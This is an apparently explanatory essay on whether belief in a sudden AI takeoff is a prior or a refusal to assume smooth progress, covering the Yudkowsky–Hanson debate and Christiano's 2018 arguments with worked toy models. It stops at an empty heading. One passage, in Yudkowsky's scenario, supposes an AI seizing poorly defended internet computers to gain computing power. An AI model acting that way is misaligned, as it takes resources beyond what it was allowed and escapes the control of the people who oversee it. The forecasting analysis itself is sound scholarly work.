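# Is belief in a sudden AI takeoff a prior of its own, or only a refusal to assume smooth progress?

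## The question and the terms it needs

Takeoff means the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody has yet observed a complete takeoff, so forecasters argue about its shape using trends, models and comparisons with other technologies. Some expect AI to become vastly more capable in steps that follow earlier trends. Others expect a sudden jump, or at least decline to rule one out. Their view is hard to classify because "I expect a discontinuity" can mean several things. The speaker may believe that technologies often advance in jumps, may have an argument about how intelligence works, or may only mean that there is little reason to trust smooth trend lines. These positions are easy to confuse, but the same evidence can weaken one without affecting the others.

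Recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain helps produce the next, is central to most accounts of takeoff. The accounts differ over when takeoff begins and ends. In *From AGI to ASI*, Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026) start it at human-level general intelligence and end it at a system more capable than large organizations of humans. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models what happens when AI developers slow down or pause, uses narrower milestones. Its takeoff runs from the "Automated Coder", a model that automates machine learning engineering, to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, and takes 18 months at full speed. Leibo and colleagues think that if progress keeps accelerating, the future may be better described as a series of transformative changes than as a single large step.

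### Speed, continuity and lead

People often argue about three separate questions as if they were one: how fast a takeoff is, whether it departs from the trend, and whether one project pulls ahead of all the others.

Writers measure the speed of an AI takeoff in several ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, presents two. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. He calls minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades to centuries slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*,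 so even this "slow" takeoff would be unlike anything in economic history. The two measures can also give opposite results. If AI improves enormously inside a laboratory before anyone sells the results, it could reach superintelligence quickly enough to count as fast by Bostrom's measure while world output has hardly changed.

*Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring speed by how much useful safety work people can do between the two milestones, instead of by calendar time. If new tools made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, they could do more than a year's work at the old rate in four days. The amount of safety work may well be what matters most for safety, but nobody has a good way to measure it. Below, speed means calendar time.

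A takeoff is continuous if it stays close to what extrapolating earlier progress would have predicted. A discontinuity is an advance far above the extrapolated line, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures its size by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivers at once. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* describes continuity as a measure of "surprise". The term does not have its mathematical meaning here, since even the most abrupt takeoff can be modeled as a continuous function of time, as Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out. The comparison is usually between one system and the system before it. In a reply reproduced in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts said that a leap during the training of a single model would interest her only if it left that model far better than its predecessor.

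A small example shows how a takeoff can be both fast and continuous. Suppose that some agreed index of AI ability doubled over 16 months, doubled again over the next 8, and again over the next 4. An observer who notices that each doubling takes half as long as the last will forecast doublings of 2 months, 1 month, two weeks and so on. After *n* further doublings the time elapsed is 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) months. Five more doublings, which multiply ability by 32, therefore take a little under four months. If that is what happens, the observer has lived through something very fast and has not been surprised at all. (The pattern cannot go on for ever, since it packs infinitely many doublings into four months. Some limit has to interrupt it.)

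The reverse is also possible. Suppose the index stands at 100 and rises by 2 points a year, and then one new system adds 20 points overnight. That jump equals ten years of progress and is a discontinuity by any reasonable standard. But if superhuman ability lies at 400, reaching it at the old rate would take another 140 years.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes the same distinction. A single mode of growth can produce a fast takeoff if it is hyperbolic or similarly steep, but a discontinuous takeoff requires a switch to a new mode, which appears as a jump in ability or in its rate of change. Real forecasts fall on both sides of this distinction. In *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff*, niplav (2024) discusses a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from automating 20 percent of tasks to automating all of them in about three years (the 10th percentile is 0.8 years, the 90th 12.5).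 niplav finds this quite fast and not very discontinuous. Christiano, the best-known defender of smooth takeoff, expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Calling a smooth takeoff "slow" obscures the difference between speed and continuity. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to be quicker on average, because AI speeds up AI development along the way, while in a sharp takeoff that help arrives only near the end.

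Whether progress counts as continuous depends on the curve that the forecaster chose to extend. In the example above, an observer who assumed a fixed doubling time of four months would have forecast about one doubling where five occurred, and would have recorded a jump worth some sixteen months of progress. AI Impacts concede that choosing the extrapolation takes judgment. The answer also depends on which quantity is measured. *takes on takeoff* points out that inputs such as computing power and investment can rise steadily while some measure further downstream jumps. If the cost of an hour of AI work drifts down from $60 to $40 while a human hour costs $50, the cost curve shows nothing unusual as it crosses $50, but hiring might change abruptly.

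Takeoffs also differ in how far one project leads the others, which CeSIA discuss as polarity. One project can get far ahead without any break in the trend. Suppose two laboratories climb the same smooth curve, six months apart. While ability doubles every two years, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower, but once it doubles every month, the same six months make the leader 64 times as capable. A discontinuity, by contrast, may leave no one ahead if the new technique is easy to copy and rivals adopt it within weeks. An argument for a discontinuity is therefore not enough to show that one project will lead, although CeSIA note that high speed does favour a lone leader.

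### Priors, disbelief and the absence of belief

A prior is the probability that a person gives to a hypothesis before counting the evidence under discussion. In a town where it rains on three days in ten at this time of year, 0.3 is a sensible prior for rain tomorrow. Suppose that clouds of a certain kind appear on the evening before 80 percent of rainy days and 20 percent of dry ones, and that they appear tonight. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of rain, 3 to 7, by the ratio of those two rates, which is 4. This gives odds of 12 to 7, or a probability of about 63 percent. In a desert town with a prior of 0.05, the same clouds raise the probability to only about 17 percent. Both estimates use the evidence correctly, and they differ because the priors differ. Two forecasters who study the same AI benchmarks can disagree about a sudden takeoff for the same reason, though they may also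 disagree about how strongly the benchmarks count as evidence.

"I don't believe it will rain" is ambiguous. Someone who says it may put the chance of rain at 5 percent and believe that it won't rain. Someone who puts the chance at 45 percent can use the same words, but believes neither that it will rain nor that it will stay dry. A traveller who has just landed in a country whose climate she knows nothing about may have no settled probability, because 20 percent seems as reasonable to her as 70. It would be a mistake to record her view as 50 percent, which is a definite opinion with definite consequences.

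The two people would bet differently on a ticket that pays $10 if it rains. The person at 45 percent should gladly buy it for $4 or sell it for $5. The traveller, whose range runs from 20 to 70 percent, has clear reason to buy only below $2 and to sell only above $7. At any price in between, she can reasonably do nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* surveys theories that treat states like hers as legitimate, whereas the orthodox view requires one exact number. The entry's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts that John Maynard Keynes argued as early as 1921 that some probabilities cannot be given a number.

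In the takeoff debate, "she does not expect smooth progress" describes the absence of a belief, while "she expects progress not to be smooth" describes a belief. The first does not entail the second, and a listener who mistakes one for the other will ask for evidence she didn't think she needed to give. Expecting smooth progress is also compatible with taking a jump seriously. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano, who defends gradual change, still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

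### Three readings of "I expect a discontinuity"

With these terms the sentence has at least three readings.

On the boldest reading, belief in a sudden takeoff expresses a jump prior, a substantial starting probability for a discontinuity before any argument about mechanism. The holder thinks jumps are common enough in the world, or in technology, to make one plausible in AI. This prior can be checked against a reference class, the set of past cases from which one takes a base rate. If big jumps turn out to be rare across technologies, the prior was too high, and AI Impacts takes the base rate to be extremely low. The holder can dispute the class by saying that AI resembles the first aeroplane more than the hundredth airliner. Years without a jump are also evidence. Someone who gave a jump a 20 percent chance in each year should have expected five such years in a row only about one time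 in three, so seeing them ought to lower the figure. They should lower it less if the prior puts most of its probability on a jump close to human-level ability.

In a threshold argument, by contrast, ability or impact rises sharply once a certain point is passed, and a mechanism explains why. In a simple version for recursive self-improvement, each unit of progress leads AI to contribute *r* further units. If *r* is below 1, the contributions shrink each round, and one unit of human effort ends up as 1/(1 − *r*) units, or 1.25 when *r* is 0.2. At *r* = 1 the total grows without limit, and above 1 each round is larger than the last. Yet raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.5 only raises the total from 1.25 to 2. A long record of smooth progress is therefore weak evidence against such an argument, provided that *r* has been small all along.

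Measuring the mechanism is a better test. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, which would put *r* between 0.1 and 0.2 on the toy scale above. Whether or not the number is right, this is the right kind of evidence against a threshold argument, and Naam asks for better data. Sarma and colleagues would watch the share of AI research that AI itself carries out, but they caution that more automation may simply be what it takes to keep up the present pace. The most damaging observation for a threshold argument would be AI passing the stated point with no change in the curve, but this test requires the proponent to state the point beforehand and not move it. A feedback loop might also produce fast progress without a discontinuity. AI Impacts observe that each step would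 be only a little faster than the last, even if people living through it could hardly tell it from a discontinuity.

The weakest reading is withheld continuity, on which the speaker gives smooth progress no special weight but does not predict a jump either. "I would not plan on progress staying smooth" expresses this more accurately than "I expect a discontinuity." The only alternative to smooth progress on this reading is a catch-all hypothesis, that none of the stated theories is true. That hypothesis makes no forecast, so a year of smooth progress cannot contradict it. The position can still be criticized with evidence that trends do deserve special weight. The best such evidence would be a record of extrapolations that were published in advance, concerned measures that matter, and proved right during changes of technique as well as between them. Trend lines fitted afterwards would prove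 little, since a smooth curve can nearly always be drawn through past events. The speaker's own conduct also matters, because anyone who calls a jump likely, or makes plans that only a likely jump would justify, is no longer withholding judgment and needs to give the reasons that a jump prior or a threshold argument would require.

The burden of proof depends on which reading is correct. Someone who holds a jump prior must defend a number against the base rate, and someone who proposes a threshold must defend a mechanism. If the view is only withheld continuity, the person who extends the trend line must show why it should hold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of sudden takeoff, objected to one way of assigning this burden in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, where he wrote of critics who choose a reference class and "demand big proof burdens". The reading also determines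 what the two sides can bet on. A jump prior implies odds on next year's benchmarks. A threshold argument may predict the same measurements as the trend until the threshold, in which case the two sides can bet only on the strength of the mechanism until late in the process. Withheld continuity may not imply any odds. The years of smooth progress so far gradually lower a jump prior but barely weaken a threshold argument. They count against withheld continuity only to the extent that they give grounds for trusting the next extrapolation.

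## 2008 to 2017: sudden takeoff as a claim argued from mechanism

The argument for a sudden takeoff goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His argument shows that a better successor is possible, but not how much better it would be or how long each round of design would take, and an explosion depends on both.

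Yudkowsky tried to argue about those missing quantities. In late 2008 he debated the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They disagreed about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which is about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a system gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself.

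### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Hard Takeoff*, one of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky began with processes in which the improver stays roughly constant. Natural selection improved hominid brains at a steady or somewhat accelerating pace, and human brains, which hardly changed, improved technology roughly exponentially. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms is both the improver and the thing improved. Yudkowsky compared this difference to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. With a constant investment, wealth grows as y = mt. With reinvestment, dy/dt = my, and wealth grows exponentially. He argued that a chain of such feedbacks should either stall or run away. A gentle takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

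A commenter correctly objected that *m* can take any value, so nothing in the equation separates slow growth from fast. A slightly richer equation, dy/dt = yᵃ, shows what Yudkowsky's claim requires. Growth is exponential only when *a* is exactly 1. Below 1 the growth rate keeps falling, and above 1 it keeps rising until *y* reaches infinity in finite time. Steady exponential growth therefore does need a coincidence, but values of *a* near 1 stay close to it for a long while. A thousandfold rise in ability halves the growth rate at *a* = 0.9 and doubles it at *a* = 1.1. The range of *a* that avoids both stalling and explosive growth is therefore wider than Yudkowsky's argument suggests, at least over the range of ability that matters for takeoff.

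His main evidence that the returns are large comes from human evolution. If each further step in intelligence had required ten times as much effort as the last, natural selection should have taken about ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. He also cites brain size. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work on 19 percent. If extra thinking brought little benefit, brains should have shrunk after such mutations, but hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better wiring seems to have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

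This is decent evidence against the view that returns on intelligence collapse before the human level. But it comes from a single lineage, and Yudkowsky grants that selection for intelligence probably strengthened over the period, which could hide some diminishing returns. For the region above the human level, he argues instead that nobody knows a reason why minds should suddenly become much harder to improve just past that point, and that human minds are bad at simple things, such as multiplying two three-digit numbers.

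Large returns would make a takeoff fast, but they would not by themselves make it depart from the trend. *Hard Takeoff* gives other reasons to expect a break. Chimpanzee and human brains are anatomically similar, yet humans are far more capable, which suggests that general intelligence might work much better once a last component is in place. Yudkowsky calls this only a light suggestion, since the two lineages have had time for many separate adaptations. An AI might also suddenly gain much more computing power. He imagines an AI whose planned improvements would take fifty years until it takes over poorly defended computers on the internet or rents a bigger cluster. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the improvements would then take five years. He most expected a break when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's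 standard textbook.

### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky illustrates the threshold with a nuclear pile. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Raising *k* by two thousandths, from 0.999 to 1.001, changes a reaction that dies out into one that is expected to keep growing. If a reaction starts with one neutron and *k* is 0.999, the expected numbers in successive generations are 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − 0.999), or 1,000 neutrons in total. If *k* is 1.001, the expected population after 10,000 generations is 1.001 to the power of 10,000, or about 22,000, and it keeps growing as long as *k* stays above 1.

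Yet an observer would at first have trouble telling the two reactions apart. After 100 generations the expected populations are about 0.90 and 1.11, and after 1,000 they are 0.37 and 2.7. At *k* = 1.001 the population needs almost 700 generations to double. If a generation lasts a second, 10,000 of them pass in under three hours, but if it lasts a month, they take more than 800 years. A sharp threshold in *k* therefore need not produce a sudden event.

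The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006. As Yudkowsky recounts, its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow because it depended on the roughly 0.6 percent of neutrons that were released late, as fission products decayed. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

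Yudkowsky's explosion scenario corresponds to a pile with a prompt *k* well above 1. He supposes that an AI can make large gains from better algorithms, or from hardware it can rent, without waiting for new chip factories. In a footnote he remarks that a gain of 0.1 percent an hour, repeatedly reinvested, is far better than a hundredfold gain in a year. (It compounds to more than six thousandfold over a year.) So besides the threshold, he assumes that the returns are large and that each round is short. Either assumption could be false of an AI that has crossed the threshold. For example, an AI that improves itself by training a successor for several months has a long generation, whatever its *k*.

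How quickly *k* changes also matters. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that a critical threshold in AI needs its own justification, beyond the general case for self-improvement, and the pile illustrates why. With a steady outside supply of neutrons, *k* works like the *r* of the earlier toy model, and at *k* = 0.9 the pile settles at ten times the supply. In AI, human researchers are the outside supply. If *k* rises slowly, AI will multiply their output tenfold before the process can sustain itself, and the trend will bend upward well before the threshold. (Christiano later made a similar reply.) But if a single new design takes *k* from 0.2 to 1.2, researchers will get almost no warning. The windfall of computing power, the last component and the grasp of AI theory are all reasons to expect *k* to jump, and the case for a discontinuity rests on them much more than on self-improvement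 as such.

Even an abrupt crossing need not surprise everyone. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. A bystander who knew only the neutron counter would have seen the level rise and flatten out each time the team withdrew the control rod a little further, and would have expected the same again. The final climb was a discontinuity relative to the counter's record but not to Fermi's theory. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, and he says he does not mean the pile as an argument by analogy. The pile shows that a small change in an input can have an abrupt effect, but not whether AI has such a threshold.

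### Hanson's case from history

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools that help improve one another and keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He argued that such loops of improvement are common but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. The closest real case he knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that most tools require "thousands of small insights" as well as key ideas, and he did not think the team had failed because it lacked a key idea. Small insights accumulate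 in a large community of builders and users, and he saw no reason why a small team of AI minds would be an exception.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, because better tools did not change their users' brains. This is a real difference between Engelbart's team and a self-improving AI, but it does not address the argument about small insights. If improving an AI takes thousands of separate discoveries, its ability should rise in small steps, even if the steps come very quickly.

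Hanson's second argument drew on all of economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted three periods of exponential growth to estimates of world output over two million years.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed relative to previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
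| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

The change to farming was sharp in this model, which Hanson attributes to competition between farming and hunting for the same land and labour. The change to industry was much more gradual, and industry does not produce most output in the model until 2020. If the next change raised the growth rate by a similar factor, the economy would start doubling every one to three weeks. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson wrote that past modes had "appeared with little warning" and that the next transition would take a few years at most.

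That forecast is far from smooth. An economy that doubles every two weeks doubles 26 times in a year, which would take about 164 years at the industrial rate in the table. Someone extrapolating the industrial curve would therefore record a discontinuity of well over a century, while someone extrapolating Hanson's sequence of growth modes would have expected a jump of this kind. Hanson relied on history throughout, but that history contains abrupt changes in the rate of growth, so relying on it does not mean assuming continuity.

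Hanson doubted that the jump would happen inside one project. He expected the whole economy to speed up, and thought information now leaks too easily between competitors for one of them to keep the gains. In his scenario, the new workers are software copies of human brains. Astral Codex Ten notes that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, which makes the scenario less relevant, though Christiano took up some of Hanson's arguments in 2018.

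The growth data are also sparse. Before 10,000 BC, they consist of two population estimates. Hanson's model projected dates of 1976 and 1996 for the next transition, and both had already passed when he revised the paper in 2000. The December 2000 version concludes only that the data "weakly" suggest a new mode within a century, and in *Testing My Growth Model* he concedes that the data on the earliest eras are pretty poor. A contributor to *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built his own statistical model, thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little to informal argument.

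Yudkowsky had a more basic objection to extending such curves, which he took from the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s the Federal Reserve tried to exploit an observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment by tolerating more inflation, but employers and workers changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. Lucas argued that a relation between two quantities can break down when the behaviour that produces it changes. Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every eighteen months. Engineers produce that doubling, so faster engineers should produce it faster. Minds running a million times as fast as human ones would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be odd to expect them to take the usual eighteen months to develop their next generation of chips.

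He also complained that everyone who argues from history chooses a different reference class. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used Moore's law, Hanson used the growth modes, and someone in an online discussion used beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Hanson replied that theorists can too easily invent underlying mechanisms and should first show that their abstractions work on familiar cases.

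Yudkowsky is right that once AI does the research, the old curve is a poor guide to how fast research will go. But the curve could bend gradually, as AI takes over more of the work, or all at once, and Lucas's lesson gives no reason to expect one over the other. Hanson's demand is reasonable here, because nobody in 2008 had measured the quantities that would settle which.

### Which reading fits

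Of the three readings of "I expect a discontinuity", the threshold argument fits Yudkowsky's texts best. He describes a mechanism, offers evidence about its strength and says roughly where he expects the break. In 2013 he explicitly rejected the kind of reasoning that would support a jump prior. He wrote that growth curves are not drawn at random from a barrel, so counting how often explosive ones have occurred proves nothing about AI. He expected foom because he thought history rules out most regular curves of cognitive returns that would not produce it. He gave simple, regular hypotheses more weight from the start, and he treated a sudden rise in difficulty just past the human level as an unsupported irregularity. So he too assumed a kind of smoothness, in how hard minds are to improve, and derived the explosion from it.

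One argument from 2008 does rest on a prior. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky describes the "antiprediction", a forecast that sounds startling but follows from spreading probability evenly over the possibilities, such as "You won't win the lottery". He then considers an AI on processors that run at two billion steps a second. If it fooms at all, he argues, it will probably need fewer than 10¹⁵ steps or more than 10¹⁹, because the range in between is narrow. That means it would take less than a week or more than a century, and in the second case a faster AI would get there first.

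The target is narrower if one starts from a wider range. Suppose that each power of ten is equally likely. If the possibilities run from a single step to 10²⁷ steps (a little more than the age of the universe), the middle range gets 4/27 of the probability, or about 15 percent. If they run only from 10¹³ to 10²¹ steps (roughly an hour and a half to 16,000 years), it gets half. Yudkowsky called this version of the argument "pretty naive", and by 2013 he allowed that the climb to superintelligence might take months or years as well as days or seconds. The argument gives a prior about speed, and implies nothing about whether the takeoff would depart from the trend.

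Other remarks by Yudkowsky sound as if he is only declining to assume smooth progress, such as his comment in *Hard Takeoff* that present life is "no good indicator of things to come". A commenter, Phil Goetz, asked why he didn't simply say "I don't know what will happen" if nobody can calculate the trajectory. Yudkowsky replied that someone who cannot predict an asteroid's exact path can still estimate the size of the small region it must pass through to hit the Earth. This reply works only if the region that leads to a gentle takeoff is small, which is a claim about returns on intelligence that someone merely declining to assume smooth progress would not need to make.

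He was far less certain about where the threshold lies. In 2013 he noted that AI designs keep exceeding earlier combinations of intelligence and brute search without causing an intelligence explosion, so the next one probably will not cause one either. He cites Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not occurred in *n* trials a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of occurring on the next, or one in twelve after ten trials. The chance that some design will cause an explosion over the coming decades is much higher, so a few years without one are only slight evidence against him. He did propose an upper bound for the threshold, an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann that explores computer science faster and more widely than any human designers have. If such an AI could not build something better than itself, he reasoned, neither could humans. His critics could test this bound,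 but only once AI is that capable.

The only bet from the 2008 exchange has the same drawback. A commenter called Unknown paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky owes him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI without attention to its goals and the world does not end. Nobody can settle the bet before superintelligence exists, and it is more about catastrophe than about how sudden the takeoff is.

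By 2017 Yudkowsky had broadened the mechanism. In a reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, which *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes, he treated recursive self-improvement as only one input to a general question of "capability gain", meaning how a cognitive system's power grows with more resources and further optimization. He pointed to Go-playing programs, which had recently improved rapidly without rewriting themselves. This was still an argument from mechanism, but it was harder to test. Researchers can in principle measure how much AI contributes to its own improvement. But under the broader argument a sudden gain in capability could come from many sources, so a low measurement of any one of them would no longer count heavily against the claim.

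## 2018: smooth progress proposed as the default

Two essays changed the debate's focus in February 2018. AI Impacts published its article on discontinuities on the 23rd, and Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* on his blog the next day. Yudkowsky and Hanson had earlier argued about which mechanism, or which stretch of history, to trust. Christiano and AI Impacts started from the expectation that AI will advance smoothly, as most technologies do, and asked whether any argument for a jump was good enough to overturn it. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) called the older debate disappointing because it had changed few minds, and offered the AI Impacts article as a collection of the reasons to expect a jump.

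Christiano thought people had misidentified the disagreement. Both sides expect superintelligent AI to transform the world very quickly, but they disagree about what the world will be like just before it arrives. In a passage of the essay that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduce, Christiano describes the fast view as one on which economic growth accelerates from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30 percent. On that view, the decisive AI appears in a world that still looks much like 2018, whereas Christiano expected weaker AI to have transformed the world by then.

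### From a slightly worse AI to a transformed world

Christiano's basic argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because a worse version of almost anything is easier to build. He also argues that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better one would bring. So the transformation should be under way before the incredibly intelligent AI arrives.

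A slightly worse AI will almost certainly come before a very powerful one, but that doesn't show it will be almost as useful. Nobody can cross a bridge that is 95 percent built. Christiano thinks AI is different because developers will build whatever is most useful at the time, even if some other design leads more directly to the most powerful AI. Similarly, a company that earns a fare for each person it takes across a river will run a ferry rather than wait for a bridge, so traffic will grow long before the bridge opens. He therefore considers progress in usefulness "much more likely to be linear".

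Christiano applies the same reasoning to generality, the ability to learn any kind of task. If generality is extremely helpful, designers will accept higher costs or lower speeds to get it as early as possible, so the first general systems will be weak. This works only if designers know some way to build a general system, however slow or expensive. Christiano thought that people could already have built very slow AI systems able to learn without limit, but he did not set out the argument and said that his case did not rest on it. Without that argument, his point about generality depends on his separate claim that progress in AI is not held up by one missing insight.

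When a reader asked how this differed from Hanson's position, Christiano replied that Hanson's more detailed claims, such as that AI is messy and has many parts, were irrelevant to this conclusion and distracted from the strongest part of the argument. The argument is cleaner without those claims, but it also loses some support. A technology with many parts usually works to some degree when a few are missing, which would be a good reason to believe that a slightly worse AI is nearly as useful.

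The premises also don't specify how much earlier the worse AI appears than the better one. Christiano separately estimated that the gap between AI that could bring 50 percent annual growth and AI that could bring 100 percent would probably be years, rather than months or decades. The test he proposed depends on this estimate.

### The output test

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. At steady growth, doubling in *n* years takes an annual rate of 2^(1/*n*) − 1, which is about 19 percent for a four-year doubling and 100 percent for a one-year doubling. He expected the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling (about 9 percent a year) before a two-year doubling (about 41 percent). World output now grows a little under 3 percent a year.

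The four-year interval has to end before the fast year begins. An interval that included most of the fast year would nearly always contain a doubling too, which would make the test trivial. If growth runs at 6, 12, 25 and 50 percent in successive years and then reaches 100 percent, output grows over the first four years by a factor of 1.06 × 1.12 × 1.25 × 1.5, or about 2.2, so the takeoff is slow. If growth instead runs at 3, 4, 11 and 33 percent before the 100 percent year, the factor is only about 1.6 and the takeoff is fast, even though the world economy has never grown by anything like 33 percent in a year.

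A fast takeoff in this sense has at most weak historical precedent. Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, searched the historical record for periods in which world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. One possible case is the beginning of agriculture around 9000 BC, because output had probably not doubled over the preceding 24,000 years, but records from that time are sparse. Output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300 without having doubled in the 1,200 years before, but it had declined between 1100 and 1300, and it had doubled within an earlier 1,200-year interval. Christiano later described his threshold as faster than historical precedent, though probably similar to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times.

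*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes how gradual technical progress could fail the test. If AI begins as a tiny part of the economy and grows much faster than the rest, it may have no major effect on world output until it is about to dominate. A reply to the post works through the arithmetic for AI that substitutes perfectly for human labour, so world output is AI output plus human output. Suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete that doubling, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

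If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling comes earlier, when AI goes from half of human output to twice as much and the total goes from 1.5 to 3. Over the preceding four years the total has risen by only about half, or by about 70 percent if human output grows at 3 percent a year. This takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output follows an unbroken exponential in both cases and anyone extrapolating it would have been right throughout. A takeoff can also count as slow despite large breaks in growth. Growth could jump overnight from 3 percent a year to 19, stay there for four years and then jump to 100. Christiano's test is a good measure of how much AI changes the economy before the explosive phase, which was what he most cared about, but it doesn't show whether progress was continuous.

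### Arguments for a jump, one at a time

Most of the essay goes through arguments for a fast takeoff in turn. Christiano gives a short answer to each and then elaborates.

| Argument for a jump | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|
| Humans far outstripped chimpanzees after small changes to the brain | Evolution was not selecting for usefulness, and developers will be |
| Someone will create human-level AI as a side effect of other work | People will see it coming and invest heavily |
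| AI needs a "secret sauce", a key insight without which little works | This seems uncommon in history, and AI should be no more prone to it |
| Ability takes off once AI becomes general enough | Developers will pay for generality early if it is so useful |
| Understanding of the world clicks into place all at once | He does not yet understand the argument |
| Powerful AI will spread far faster than today's AI | AI of intermediate power will take an intermediate time to spread |
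| AI will improve itself | AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come first |
| A model can go from very poor to excellent within days of training | Someone else can train a slightly worse model beforehand |

In the last three rows Christiano applies his basic argument again. His answers show that each mechanism is compatible with smooth change, but smooth change also requires the intermediate stage to last long enough to matter. If an AI of intermediate power needs two years to spread through the economy, but a much better one replaces it after six months, then it will have existed, as Christiano expected, but hardly affected world output. Similarly, an AI that stayed mediocre at self-improvement for five years would bend the trend upward, but few people outside the laboratory would notice if that stage lasted only a week.

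An answer of this kind also weakens an argument more when the smooth explanation was plausible to begin with. Christiano makes this point about the chimpanzee comparison, and it holds generally. Suppose an observation looks like evidence that intelligence comes in jumps, but some ordinary cause had a one in two chance of producing it even if intelligence does not come in jumps. The observation can then at most double the odds in favour of jumps. If the ordinary cause had only a one in ten chance, the odds could rise as much as tenfold. For each piece of evidence, Christiano therefore needs a smooth explanation that was fairly likely beforehand.

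A reader could find each argument for a jump unconvincing and still have reason to take a jump seriously, because at least one of them is more likely to be right than any particular one. If eight independent arguments each had a 10 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent. The true figure would be lower because these arguments are not independent: several assume that AI lacks some crucial ingredient.

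Christiano suspected that his list was missing the core arguments for a fast takeoff, or that he had not stated them properly, and he asked proponents to explain where their intuitions came from. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff one chance in three. Eight independent arguments, each with a 5 percent chance of being right, would produce almost exactly that probability, but some of it may belong to arguments that nobody had yet put to him. If so, the leading defender of the continuity default was himself giving some probability to a catch-all hypothesis.

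### What supports the default

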